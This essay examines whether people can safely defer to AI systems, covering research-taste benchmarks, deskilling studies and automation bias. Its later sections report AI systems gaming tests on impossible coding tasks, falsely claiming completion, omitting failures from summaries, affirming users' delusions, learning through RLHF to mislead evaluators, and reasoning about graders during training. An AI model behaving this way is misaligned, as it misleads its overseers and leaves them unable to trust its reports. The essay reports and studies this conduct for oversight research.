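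Delegating only some decisions requires far less. In one of their examples, a box contains −5, 3 or 8 points with equal probability, and Alice can open it or walk away with nothing. Opening it every time earns her 2 points on average. Bob sees one of the two numbers that aren't in the box. If he wanted exactly what Alice wants, letting him choose would raise her average to 2.33. But Bob is equally likely to overvalue opening the box by 4 points or undervalue it by 3, which lowers Alice's average to 1.92. That is less than she gets by always opening the box, so she should choose for herself. If he overvalued it by only half a point, or undervalued it by one, he would still make the choices Alice wants and she would average 2.33.

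An AI may also have opportunities that people lack. In another example, Bob thinks exactly as Alice does but can reach two good boxes that she can't, which raises the average from 0.67 points to 1.9. Alice would gain from using him even if he kept one point for himself each time. But an AI could also reach worse boxes than a person could, for example by entering a negotiation with far higher stakes than a person would have entered.

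These results support deferring to AI on one kind of decision at a time. They don't rule out Greenblatt's plan, because he never claims that the AI would be better at every decision. He compares deferring with the alternatives, and thinks a developer with very little time left might reasonably defer even to systems that are probably scheming, although that developer would be making a desperate gamble rather than relying on trust the systems had earned.

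### How good is AI's research judgement?

Two tests measure the kind of judgement that AI safety researchers would be handing over. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how well AI models choose experiments and learn from them. The models only described experiments, and the same separate coding agent ran them all, so the models' coding skill didn't affect the result. There were eight open-ended AI research tasks, and each attempt could use up to 40 hours on a single AI chip. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts, with at least two on each task, and used the best human attempt as the standard.

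Claude Opus 5.5 reached comparable scores 2.3 times as efficiently as the best experts (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). An average run cost $282, and a human attempt cost $9,123. The efficiency of leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. The quality of their final results has grown more slowly, doubling about every 14.6 months with no sign of acceleration.

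The tasks suited machines in that each had a quick, reliable score. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, the efficiency of an earlier model, Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 times the experts' to 0.54. The drop could be chance, since there were only four tasks, and the experts never attempted the harder version. Models also handled uncertainty worse than the best people. The strongest experts first measured how much results varied at random and later ignored any improvement smaller than that, whereas Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check its result. Jaffe and Sherburn found no truly new component in any of the 540 AI submissions they classified, or in any of the human ones.

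TasteVal gave every model its problem, and choosing the problem may be harder. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) found that the newest models designed better studies than a leading political scientist's published ones, but mostly failed to pick better questions. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) had models propose research from the literature available in 2025 and compared the proposals with what researchers published in 2026. The models matched the broad directions but fell far behind on concrete approaches, though this measure counts a good idea as a miss if nobody pursued it.

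Safety research often has no score, so *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) uses the opinions of experienced researchers instead. Ten of them rated 135 AI-written safety research proposals, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their ratings. The benchmark keeps 92 pairs of proposals in which a confident researcher rated one at least two points higher than the other on a five-point scale. Other researchers' ratings agreed with that preference an estimated 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, and most other models did no better than chance. With so few pairs, each model's figure could be off by about ten percentage points.

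A reader of *TASTE* objected that the researchers could discuss and revise their ratings while the models could not. The reply was that giving models more reasoning effort is a more principled comparison. Extra effort did raise Fable 5's score from 48% to 60%, but reasoning longer isn't the same as hearing a colleague's objection, so the true gap between researchers and models may be smaller than the test found. The test also came too early to include Opus 5.5.

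The human results matter just as much for deference. Before discussion, and without filtering by confidence, researchers agreed with one another only 53% of the time, barely better than chance. In the recorded discussions, Baig and colleagues traced 17% of the disagreements to somebody misreading a proposal, and 23% to different expectations about, for example, whether a technique would generalise. Misreadings are easy to fix, but different expectations are much closer to Yudkowsky's worry, because a developer training an AI on such ratings would have to decide whose expectations to teach it.

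Together, the two tests support handing over to AI the design of experiments with a clear score, perhaps soon. They give much less support for letting AI decide which safety research is worth doing, and neither was designed to detect scheming.

### Lost skill before and after a handover

If people defer to AI systems that are trustworthy and stay that way, later losing the skill to check them matters little for safety, because the direct path leads to harm only when systems are misaligned. The standalone view's objection would remain, and Greenblatt lists a catastrophic decline in people's ability to find out what is true among the dangers the systems would have to manage.

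Some human skill would remain useful after the handover. Greenblatt wants people to keep the decisions that depend most on human values, such as how to govern the world in the long run, and he expects AI systems to ask people for advice at first. The systems might also conclude that the handover was a mistake and hand decisions back. A government or laboratory that had kept its committees but lost its experts would then have the authority to make those decisions but little idea how to make them well.

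Loss of human skill is far more dangerous before people hand decisions over to AI than afterwards. Suppose half of the AI systems that developers put forward for deference are trustworthy, and reviewers approve 95% of the trustworthy systems and 10% of the untrustworthy ones. About 90% of the approved systems are then trustworthy. If the reviewers' judgement declines until they approve 40% of the untrustworthy systems, that share falls to about 70%. People may be unable to undo full deference to the wrong system, whereas a reviewer who misses a bug can usually fix it the following week.

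The same people also have to design the tests a system must pass, and Greenblatt thinks AI can't speed up much of this work until it is nearly good enough to defer to. Much of the work depends on research taste, and Fable 5 still trailed human researchers on that in August 2026. Any shortage of experts caused by automating junior work would therefore come when laboratories most need good judges. A new safety researcher takes years to train, while at the pace TasteVal measured, models become about sixteen times as efficient at choosing experiments in a year.

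## Does working with AI weaken the skills that checking needs?

The people who judge whether an AI system deserves trust mostly learned to do so through years of technical work. AI could make such people scarce in three ways. Experts may lose skills they stop using, learners may never acquire those skills, and talented people may avoid fields in which they see no future. Each possibility needs its own evidence, because an expert could lose skills within months, while a fall in recruitment might take a decade to cause a shortage.

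People's results while using AI reveal little about how it affects their skills. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out that data on AI use mostly show people applying skills they already have, and rarely show whether anyone is gaining new ones. The paper does not treat current evidence as proof that AI is eroding learning on a large scale. Studies that take the AI away and test people alone are more informative.

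### Experts who work with AI

The best-known evidence that experts lose skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor searches the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres. Each doctor had already performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In late 2021 the centres introduced an AI system that marks suspected growths on the screen, which they then used on some days and not others. In the three months before the AI arrived, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations. In the three months afterwards, the rate was 22.4% in the 648 examinations they did without AI, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

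A before-and-after comparison can't show that AI caused the fall, because other things may have changed at the same time. To isolate the effect of AI, researchers would also need similar centres that did not adopt it:

effect of AI = (change at centres with AI) − (change at centres without AI)

Budzyń and colleagues had no centres without AI to compare with. If detection at such centres had fallen from 28% to 24% over the same months, AI could account for only two points of the six-percentage-point drop.

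Other things also changed between the two periods. On January 1, 2022, Poland suspended its national screening programme for bowel cancer, and the centres used the freed capacity to see more patients from their waiting lists. They carried out 1,382 examinations in the second period, with and without AI, up from 795 in the first. The new patients were slightly younger and more of them were men. The fall remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex, but they did not know why more than a third of the patients had come for an examination. They also had no record of how long the doctors spent withdrawing the endoscope, so they couldn't rule out that busier doctors were hurrying.

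Chance may also have contributed to the fall in detection rates. The centre with the highest rate beforehand, 39.7%, had the largest fall, 12.1 percentage points. An unusually high rate is often partly due to chance and tends to drop back by itself.

With the AI switched on, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, a lower rate than they had achieved alone before the AI arrived, although the difference was not statistically significant. This is also puzzling, because earlier randomised trials had found that such systems raise detection by about eight percentage points. The patients in the second period may have had fewer adenomas, or the doctors may have been searching so much less well that the AI could not make up for it.

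Even if AI did cause the fall, the doctors may not have lost any skill. They had 28 years of experience on average, and three months is a short time to lose skills built over that long. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that the doctors became less motivated and focused, and cite a mammography experiment in which physicians' detection got worse when they expected AI support. Inattention harms patients just as much as lost skill, but it is probably easier to reverse.

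A longer study in Japan found no decline. Okumura and colleagues followed 53 doctors at one centre through 4,712 colonoscopies over three years. *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026) reports that doctors who had found adenomas in at least 25% of earlier examinations kept improving when they worked without AI, while the rest showed no significant change. An editorial about the study, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls this reassuring but notes that the research team included developers of the AI system. The editorial also says the decline in the Polish study was greatest among less experienced doctors, although Budzyń and colleagues studied only highly experienced ones. The Japanese study also lacked a group of doctors who never used AI, so the improvement may have come from three more years of practice.

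Doctors in both countries still did many examinations without AI. An engineer whose agent writes all the code gets no such practice, so neither study shows what happens to people who rely on AI completely. *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) describes a 2018 study that comes closer. It looked at accountants who had used automated software, though not AI, for more than a decade. When the software was gone, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. The study covered only one group, and people may forget routine procedures before they lose the ability to spot suspicious accounts.

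### Learners who have AI help

Experiments are easier to run on learners than on experts, because researchers can choose something nobody in the study knows yet. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes to complete two small tasks using Trio, a code library none of them had used before. Half, chosen at random, could use a chatbot that could write the whole solution. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI. Those with the chatbot averaged 50% on the quiz, compared with 67% for the others, and were not significantly faster at the tasks.

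The way people used the chatbot seemed to matter. The seven programmers who asked it only about concepts and fixed their own errors averaged 65% on the quiz. The four who let it write everything averaged 39%, and another four who repeatedly asked it to check or repair their code averaged 24%. But these groups are tiny, and the programmers chose how to use the chatbot, so the weaker ones may have relied on it more.

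Participants also had little reason to learn, because Shen and Tamkin paid them a flat fee and told them to work as fast as they could. Everyone took the quiz right after the task, so the experiment doesn't show whether the gap would have lasted.

*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) reports a similar result with logic puzzles. People who asked for AI help did worse than others after the help was removed, and they asked more often when help cost them less. These participants also chose whether to ask, but the researchers had measured everyone's unaided ability beforehand.

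*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani et al., 2024) reports a much larger trial, with nearly 1,000 high-school students, covering about 15% of their mathematics curriculum. One group practised with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot that would give them answers, a second used a guided tutor, which was the same model instructed to help students work through problems, and a third had no AI. Practice scores were 48% higher with the chatbot than without AI, and 127% higher with the tutor. All the students then took an exam without AI. Those who had used the chatbot scored 17% worse than the group that had practised without AI, and those who had used the tutor scored about the same as that group.

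The guided tutor's large advantage in practice disappeared in the exam, though the tutor did no measurable harm. A school that looked only at practice scores would have thought both tools were very successful. The trial covered one subject and an early model, and did not follow students over several years.

Withholding answers is not always better, however. In *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort* (Fischer, Rau and Rilke, 2025), 334 university students prepared for an exam and were rewarded for good results. Students with an AI tutor scored 0.23 standard deviations higher than those with only a textbook, enough to move an average student to about the 59th percentile. Students who could use the tutor from the start did better than those who had to read alone first. These students had a reason to learn, unlike Shen and Tamkin's programmers, which may partly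 explain why the results differ.

*Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) also reports a gain from studying with AI. Students without AI improved from 31% to 56% on a test after studying, and access to AI while studying added another 7 points. The test rules forbade AI, but some of those 7 points may not reflect learning, because students with AI access were also more likely to break the rules on a test in the first session.

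### Tutoring trials in 2026

The results of four larger trials reported in 2026 range from clear gains to a clear loss. *Teaching with Gemini* (LearnLM Team at Google and Fab AI, 2026) tested Google's AI tutor in schools in Sierra Leone, and *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) tested Khan Academy's in schools in Tennessee. *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance* (Liu, Sweet and colleagues) studied a tutor built into existing university courses. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (Li, Bray and colleagues, 2026) studied AI tools that instructors designed themselves.

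| Trial | Sample | Comparison | Effect, in standard deviations | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Teaching with Gemini* | 1,763 pupils in 48 classrooms | AI in half of maths lessons for eight weeks, against ordinary lessons | +0.26 | The tool's maker ran the trial |
| Oreopoulos and Low | 18 middle schools over two years | Khan Academy with its AI tutor, against existing remedial maths sessions | +0.06 to +0.08 a year | Pupils seldom used the tutor |
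| Liu and colleagues | 2,379 students with 30 instructors | Sections of a course with the tutor, against sections without it | −0.37 | Final grades are not a direct test of unaided skill |
| Li and colleagues | 7,200 students in 55 classes | Instructors' own AI tools, against classes that adopted them a term later | +0.26 to +0.32 | The trial can't show which tools worked |

In Sierra Leone, teachers planned each lesson, pupils worked with the AI in pairs, and the class then discussed what they had learned. The AI asked guiding questions in 76% of its messages and gave direct solutions in only 2%. An outside organisation wrote and ran the tests, which reduces the concern that Google was assessing its own product. Pupils who were already good at maths gained most. The true average effect could be anywhere from almost zero to nearly twice the estimate (95% confidence interval 0.03 to 0.49).

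The Tennessee pupils gained about as much as pupils usually gain from Khan Academy without AI. Oreopoulos told Chalkbeat that the technology is ready for a keen student who wants a good tutor, but that "most students don't use it that way".

At the university Liu and colleagues studied, students with the tutor participated much less in the course's online learning system (by 0.90 standard deviations). The tutor may have replaced work that would have taught them more. If instructors gave marks for participation, grades could also have fallen without students knowing any less. The estimated loss was 0.29 standard deviations, with weaker evidence, when the analysis covered all courses rather than only those that had sections both with and without the tutor.

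Li and colleagues measured unaided skill more directly, mostly with supervised exams on paper. They also compared the change in each class's results with the change in similar classes that did not have the tools yet, which was impossible in the colonoscopy study. The instructors built practice tutors, role-plays and simulated companies, and most required students to attempt a problem before seeing the answer. Most classes were in applied science and mathematics. Few used the tools for more than one term, so the trial doesn't show whether the benefit continues.

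Some gains may be short-lived. In *Making AI Tutoring Productive*, Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues (2026) gave students a delayed test after mathematics practice. Even the most encouraging gains on this test were only marginally significant, and they came mainly on material the students had practised.

*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (LearnLM Team at Google and Eedi, 2025) reports a UK trial with 165 secondary-school pupils in which human tutors checked, and could revise, every message that the AI drafted. Pupils taught this way solved 66.2% of new problems on later topics, compared with 60.7% for pupils taught by human tutors alone. But a school would still need to employ enough good tutors to check the AI.

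### Learning on the job

Future overseers will do much of their learning at work, where finishing the job usually matters more than learning from it. *When AI Builds Skill, and When It Erodes It* (Tsipursky, 2026) describes the most encouraging evidence, a study of 5,172 customer support agents at one company. An AI assistant suggested replies during live conversations, and agents resolved 15% more issues an hour on average. Newer and less skilled agents gained the most. When the assistant was temporarily unavailable, agents who had used it kept some of their improvement. They seem to have picked up ways of talking to customers that better agents already used.

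The outages were not a planned test, and a good reply to an unhappy customer is easier to copy than the reasoning behind a piece of software. Tsipursky suggests that the agents learned because they could revise the AI's suggestions and see how customers reacted, whereas a student who copies a solution skips the practice. No experiment has yet compared these explanations directly. In two other studies that Shen and Tamkin cite, the improvement did not last. Non-technical consultants lost their new data-science abilities when they no longer had the AI, and people who had written better posts and performance reviews with AI did no better when they later wrote without it.

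*When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) follows 10,419 users of Codeforces, a practice site for competitive programmers, from 2018 to 2025. Stronger signs of reliance on AI went with slower improvement among ordinary users, but not among those who had reached elite contests. Contests that ban AI may select people who use it to practise more rather than to avoid practice. The records can't show that AI use caused the slower improvement, since people who were losing interest might also have started to rely on AI.

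Widely discussed recordings of brain activity during AI use are weaker evidence about skill than they may seem. Kosmyna and colleagues (2025) used EEG, which measures electrical signals at the scalp, to record people's brain activity as they wrote essays with or without AI. Liu and colleagues mention that the two groups showed different neural engagement, which is unsurprising when one group has help with the writing. Similarly, a driver probably thinks less about the route when using satellite navigation, but only a later drive without it would show whether they had become worse at finding their way.

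The experiments suggest that people learn less when AI finishes the work for them, and can learn more when it gives them extra practice or explanations. Much of the evidence for gains comes from classrooms where a teacher or researcher had set up the work to help students learn. A junior engineer with a release deadline is more like Shen and Tamkin's programmers than like those students.

### Fewer people entering a field

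Training will not produce experts if nobody signs up for it. Mathematics is an early place to look for such a shortage, because AI solved several famous problems in the field in 2026. For *Early career researcher responses to AI in math*, Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff (2026) surveyed 268 graduate students and postdoctoral researchers from nearly 60 institutions in September and early October. Of the 266 who answered the question, 69.9% said they had become less likely to stay in academic mathematics over the previous couple of months.

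This figure measures what people expected to do rather than how many left. It also doesn't show how much people's plans had changed, because somebody whose chance of staying fell from 95% to 90% counts the same as somebody who had decided to leave. The survey spread through department email lists and word of mouth, so worried people may have been more likely to answer. Brandenberger and colleagues say the survey is not rigorous data collection. Almost all the answers arrived before OpenAI released more than 700 AI-generated solutions on October 6, which may have changed people's minds again.

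The written answers suggest how recruitment and training could decline together. One researcher's first paper came from a simple but tedious calculation that an older student had handed them. AI could now do such a calculation easily, but doing it gave the researcher a project and a mentor. Another respondent worried that a university would rather spend $2,000 on AI than $40,000 a year on a postdoctoral researcher. A third was considering a move into AI safety, so some of the people mathematics loses could go into oversight.

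A fall in recruitment would take a long time to reduce the number of experts. Suppose a field takes in 100 people a year, who need ten years to become experts and then work for another twenty, so the field has 2,000 experts. If the intake drops to 70 a year, the number of experts will stay at 2,000 for ten years, then fall to 1,400 over the next twenty. Newer fields such as AI safety may train people faster, but the delay is still likely to be years.

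Greenblatt expects developers to be under pressure to decide within the next few years whether to defer to AI. If they do decide that soon, they will mostly depend on people who are already trained, so experts losing their skills would be a more immediate danger than too few students entering the field. Recruitment matters much more if people have to oversee AI for decades.

### Doing a task and judging it

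Lin and colleagues argue that developers can get worse at writing code and still oversee it well, as long as they understand how the code should work. If so, AI could cause a lot of deskilling without weakening oversight much. Most of the studies above can't settle this because they measured how well people did a task themselves.

How much the two abilities overlap depends partly on the kind of mistake. If an AI system marks a harmless fold of tissue as an adenoma, the doctor only has to examine that spot. If it misses an adenoma, the doctor has to search the rest of the bowel, as in a colonoscopy without AI. The refund engineer faces a similar search when an agent's code correctly handles every case it covers but leaves out gift cards. Somebody who has become worse at the task is therefore likely to miss more of the AI's omissions, even if they still judge the claims it does make well. This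 makes the colonoscopy result more relevant to oversight than, say, a finding that people write code more slowly.

Shen and Tamkin tested error-finding after AI use, with a quiz they designed with AI supervision in mind. It covered finding faults in code, understanding what code does, and the ideas behind the Trio library. The gap between people who had worked with a chatbot and those who had not was largest on finding faults and smallest on understanding code. Shen and Tamkin think this is because people without the chatbot ran into more errors and had to fix them. If they are right, people learn to spot mistakes partly by making their own, and reading an agent's finished code would be a poor substitute.

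That would be bad for oversight, but the evidence is still thin. Shen and Tamkin did not plan the comparison between question types in advance, and their quiz had only 14 questions. They also left out questions that required people to write code, so the results don't show whether the programmers with the chatbot fell further behind at judging code than at writing it. The experiment also tested people who were learning something new, whereas an engineer who has found faults in other people's code for twenty years may keep that ability long after they stop writing code.

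### An experiment that would decide it

Researchers would need to test the same people's ability to write and review code before and after a long period of working with AI. They could recruit 500 experienced engineers and randomly assign half to write code themselves for a year, while the other half only review code written by agents. Everyone would take two tests without AI at the start, after six months and at the end. In one, they would write a change to unfamiliar software. In the other, they would review 40 changes by an agent, half of them with planted faults, including some that omit a necessary case. The other half would be sound, because otherwise a reviewer who rejected everything would get a perfect score.

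With 250 engineers in each group, the experiment would have about an 80% chance of detecting a five-point difference between the groups in the average share of faults caught, if the standard deviation among engineers is 20 points. Shen and Tamkin had 26 people in each group.

If the engineers who only reviewed code became worse at writing it but caught as many faults as before, fears about experts losing their judgement would be much harder to defend. If they also caught fewer faults than the engineers who kept writing, that would provide the direct evidence now missing for the argument that deskilling leads to loss of control. The researchers could then have everyone work without AI for a month and repeat the tests. A quick recovery would suggest that people had been rusty or inattentive, and a slow one that they had lost knowledge. The researchers would also need to run a parallel trial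 with trainees, because trainees have no old skill to fall back on.

Keeping people away from AI would be the hardest part. In one of Shen and Tamkin's pilot studies, 35% of the group assigned to work without AI used it anyway, and in another about a quarter did despite explicit warnings. Few companies would now bar 250 engineers from using agents for a year. They might agree to give a new agent to randomly chosen teams six months before the others, much as Li and colleagues delayed AI tools by a term in some classes. But if the waiting teams already used an older agent, the comparison would show only the effect of relying on AI more heavily, and six months might be too short to reveal a slow loss of judgement.

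## Do people notice when an AI is wrong?

An engineer can know a refund system well and still approve a change that breaks it, because they are tired, trust the AI agent or look in the wrong file. They would still pass a test of their skills the next morning. Failures like this may be easier to fix than lasting skill loss, but only if the engineer had what they needed to catch the error.

### How checking fails in the moment

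Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong. It can lead people to act when they shouldn't, for example by paying a refund because the system recommends it. It can also lead them to overlook a problem because the system raised no alarm.

People are more likely to agree with an AI system's decision if they see it before forming their own, as Mitchell and colleagues note. This effect is called anchoring. For example, an engineer who has already worked out that a customer is owed $40 will question an agent's figure of $60, but one who sees the $60 first may start looking for reasons why it is right. Anyone who reviews an agent's finished work sees the agent's answer first.

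Approval fatigue is hard to resist because nearly all of an agent's permission requests are harmless. If one request in 500 is dangerous, an engineer who approves every request without reading it is right 99.8% of the time and finishes sooner than a careful colleague.

Even a rested and sceptical overseer can lose situation awareness, which is researchers' term for knowing what the system is doing. Someone who returns to an agent after three hours has to piece together which files it changed, what it tried and gave up on, and what it is about to do. Mitchell and colleagues point out that this information is scattered across the agent's written reasoning, its tool calls and the messages between its parts, some of which change or disappear. The user may be unable to answer a simple question, such as why the agent abandoned its first plan.

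### Following wrong answers

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) measured how often people accept wrong answers from a chatbot. Their three experiments, with 1,372 participants in total, used seven puzzles that each have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Some participants could consult a chatbot next to each question. Shaw and Nave had secretly instructed it to give the right answer to a random selection of the questions and the tempting wrong answer to the rest, always with a short explanation.

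In the first experiment, people without the chatbot answered 45.8% of the questions correctly. People who could use it got 71.0% right when its answer was correct and 31.5% right when its answer was wrong. They consulted it on just over half of the questions. When they did, they followed 92.7% of its correct answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones.

Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", meaning adopting an AI system's answer with little scrutiny. But the 79.8% figure exaggerates how much the chatbot misled people, because its wrong answers were the ones people tend to reach on their own. The fall in accuracy is a better measure. Wrong advice lowered accuracy by 14.3 percentage points, even though people asked for advice on only 52.8% of those questions. If the chatbot had no effect when people didn't consult it, it turned a right answer into a wrong one in about 27 of every 100 consultations.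 In another 53 or so, people followed the chatbot but would probably have been wrong without it.

Even 27 in 100 is a lot for puzzles that need only simple arithmetic. People did not seem to realise it was happening. Average confidence was 77.0% with the chatbot and 65.3% without it, and it was not significantly lower among people who happened to get more wrong answers from the chatbot. In the third experiment, participants rated their confidence after each question, and the ratings were about the same whether the chatbot had been right or wrong. People were still somewhat more likely to be right when they felt more confident.

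The second experiment gave some participants only 30 seconds per question. They followed wrong advice about as often as people with unlimited time (72.3% against 74.6%), but when they noticed a mistake, they were less able to work out the correct answer. When Shaw and Nave pooled the experiments, people under time pressure who received a wrong answer rejected it and found the right one only 6.2% of the time, and rejected it but still got the question wrong 13.8% of the time.

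In the third experiment, some participants received 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and learned immediately whether they had been right. They rejected 42.3% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20.0% in the control group. Nobody had taught them how to solve the puzzles, so they were probably trying harder, trusting the chatbot less, or both. The experiment can't show which, because the same people received both the money and the feedback, and the feedback exposed the chatbot's mistakes. They still got only 45.5% right when the chatbot was wrong, compared with 64.2% on a question where they had no chatbot.

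People who trusted AI more were more likely to follow its wrong answers, and in the first experiment, people who did better on a short reasoning test were less likely to follow them. Professional reviewers might do better than these participants, since finding faults is their job. They might also do worse, because they have much less reason to doubt a good coding agent than the participants had to doubt this chatbot, which was wrong half the time.

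### Plans, tests and reports of success

A coding agent gives its reviewer several things that look like evidence, including a plan, passing tests and a summary of the work. In a study by Dhanorkar and colleagues, cited by Mitchell and colleagues, the experienced developers mentioned earlier relied on an agent's plan and on passing tests. They had also become "cognitively distant from the code they must review", which made even simple problems hard to find and fix. Experts were more at risk when they worked slightly outside their own field, such as in a programming language new to them.

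These shortcuts save time and usually work. But an agent writes its plan before it runs into difficulties, and it may also have written the tests. Mitchell and colleagues document these habits among developers but give no figure for how many faults they let through.

The habits are riskiest when an agent is stuck. Developers test how agents behave in that situation by giving them coding tasks that have no honest solution. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) cites two such results from system cards, the reports that companies publish on the testing of new models. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests in 45% of impossible tasks. GPT-5.5 falsely reported completing an impossible task in 29% of samples, compared with 7% for the previous model, GPT-5.4.

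An AI can cheat on a coding task by writing code that recognises the test inputs and returns the expected answers. Suppose a test checks that a customer who cancels a $50 order gets $50 back. Code that always refunds $50 would pass, and a reviewer who only glanced at the test results would not notice the problem. To find it, the reviewer would have to read the code or try an order of a different size.

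Neither percentage applies to ordinary work, because most tasks that people give to agents are possible. Clear instructions also help. When testers told Opus 4.7 not to cheat, its rate fell to 12.5%. But people often don't know beforehand whether a task is possible, and they rely on the agent to tell them if it isn't.

Later models have improved in some ways. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 describes a test in which the model receives the record of a coding job that went partly wrong, with failing tests, missing features or unapproved design decisions. A user then asks for a summary, sometimes adding that it looks like a great job. Opus 4.8 left out the important failures 3.7% of the time, compared with 27.6% for the more capable Claude Mythos Preview. The rate in everyday use could be higher, because the records were shorter than those of many real jobs and the model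 had not done the work itself.

In another of Anthropic's tests, a few data points were faulty and the existing code handled them badly, such as by counting a broken measurement as zero. Earlier models often noticed the problem but still reported the resulting number, which Opus 4.8 never did. For users who see only the final number, the model's handling of the problem matters more than their own vigilance, because they can't see the faulty data.

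Progress has been uneven, however. OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 was more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what the user intended in coding tasks. An overseer who had learned what to watch for in one model would have to learn again for the next.

### How users rate conversations that mislead them

Outside coding, most people who use AI have no tests to run, so their own reaction is often the only check. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) searched 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025 for any that could lead users to hold false beliefs, adopt moral judgements that were not their own, or take actions they might regret. To protect privacy, Claude models classified the conversations and summarised the patterns. More than 95% of Claude's ratings were within one level of a human's on a four-level scale, which is a fairly loose standard.

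Severe cases were rare. The most common severe kind, in which the AI confirmed delusions or supplied invented information, occurred in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At that rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such cases daily. Moderate or severe cases of any kind occurred in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1% of those about software development. The study therefore provides little evidence about how often code reviewers are misled.

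The false belief usually started with the user, who might suspect, for example, that colleagues were spying on them. The AI agreed emphatically, and the user built on that agreement and returned for more of it. Users rarely checked the claims against anything else. Sharma and colleagues found signs in 0.048% of conversations that a user had adopted a distorted belief, and most of these users expressed continued belief rather than regret. The true figure is probably higher, because people who act on bad advice may never return to mention it.

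In a separate set of conversations that users had chosen to rate, those with moderate or severe potential for harm received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than the baseline. People who give ratings may differ from those who don't, and the finding doesn't show that users liked the harmful part. But a developer who trained a model on these ratings would be rewarding some of the conversations that misled people most. Sharma and colleagues also tested a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, and it sometimes scored the more harmful response higher.

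### Why training on approval leaves the errors people miss

Training on human approval corrects the mistakes that people notice, but not the ones they miss. Bowkis and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute conclude that the remaining errors will be concentrated among those reviewers are least likely to catch. This can happen even if the model has no hidden aim.

Suppose an agent makes ten mistakes in every 100 pieces of work. Five are obvious, and reviewers catch 90% of them. The other five are subtle, and reviewers catch 10%. If training removes each kind of mistake in proportion to how often reviewers catch it, 0.5 obvious mistakes and 4.5 subtle ones remain.

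| | Mistakes per 100 pieces of work | Share that reviewers catch | Mistakes that get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10 | 50% | 5.0 |
| After training | 5 | 18% | 4.1 |

The agent now makes half as many mistakes, but only slightly fewer get through. The reviewers have not changed, yet they catch 18% of the mistakes instead of 50%. They may also become too trusting, because they see far fewer mistakes.

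Worse, training can make subtle mistakes more common if work that looks right is easier to produce than work that is right. Wen, Zhong and colleagues gave an early demonstration in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). They trained models on human preferences in the standard way, without asking them to deceive anyone, then gave people a few minutes to judge each answer. Training made the answers more convincing but no more correct. The rate at which people accepted wrong answers rose by about 24 percentage points on questions about a long text and 18 points on programming problems. Some of the trained model's faulty programs passed every test the evaluators wrote, and they were harder to read.

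Those models were weak by the standards of 2026, and the evaluators had little time. More recent evidence comes from the written reasoning of much stronger models. Anthropic found that an early version of Opus 4.8, partway through training, sometimes speculated about how a grader would score its work, even when it hadn't been told there was a grader. While preparing a social media post for a business, it listed what the grader "probably checks" and worked through the list. Anthropic interprets such cases as a sign that the model, at that stage, prioritized appearing to succeed over actually succeeding.

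One later transcript comes closer to the mechanism that Bowkis and colleagues describe. A version of Opus 4.8 without its usual safeguards faced a task with two conflicting requirements, and chose to do well on the one that was easier to check because a grader probably couldn't verify the other. This was a single case among the 780 transcripts Anthropic screened. Anthropic saw no clear examples of the social media kind of reasoning in the finished model, which outwardly behaved more honestly than its predecessors. Training therefore doesn't have to produce a deceptive model, even when the model starts to reason about its graders during training.

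Agents may also make mistakes that no human would, so reviewers don't think to look for them. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of an agent that builds a test for scheming and names the file "scheming_test.py", which could reveal to the model that it is being tested. This takes seconds to fix once somebody points it out. Bowkis and colleagues also say that many errors are still relatively easy to catch, but they expect this to change as people give agents work that is harder to verify.

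### Attention or knowledge

The bat-and-ball problem gives people everything they need to solve it. If someone accepts the wrong answer of 10 cents from a chatbot when they would have found the right one alone, the problem is inattention or misplaced trust. A manager whose agent leaves a failed test out of its summary could read that summary ten times without finding the fault, but might find it in minutes with the test log. No log would help users who ask an AI whether their partner is manipulating them, because neither they nor the AI has access to the partner's thoughts. The distorted beliefs that Sharma and colleagues studied were most often about other people's thoughts and feelings.

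An organisation can give reviewers more information and time if it is willing to pay for them. It is harder to tell whether a reviewer who has both fails because they aren't paying attention or because they don't know enough. The puzzle experiments suggest that attention and trust matter a great deal, because money and feedback more than doubled how often people rejected wrong answers. But this may not apply to reviewing AI research, because most adults can do the arithmetic in those puzzles, while few can judge whether an experiment on an AI system's honesty supports its conclusion.

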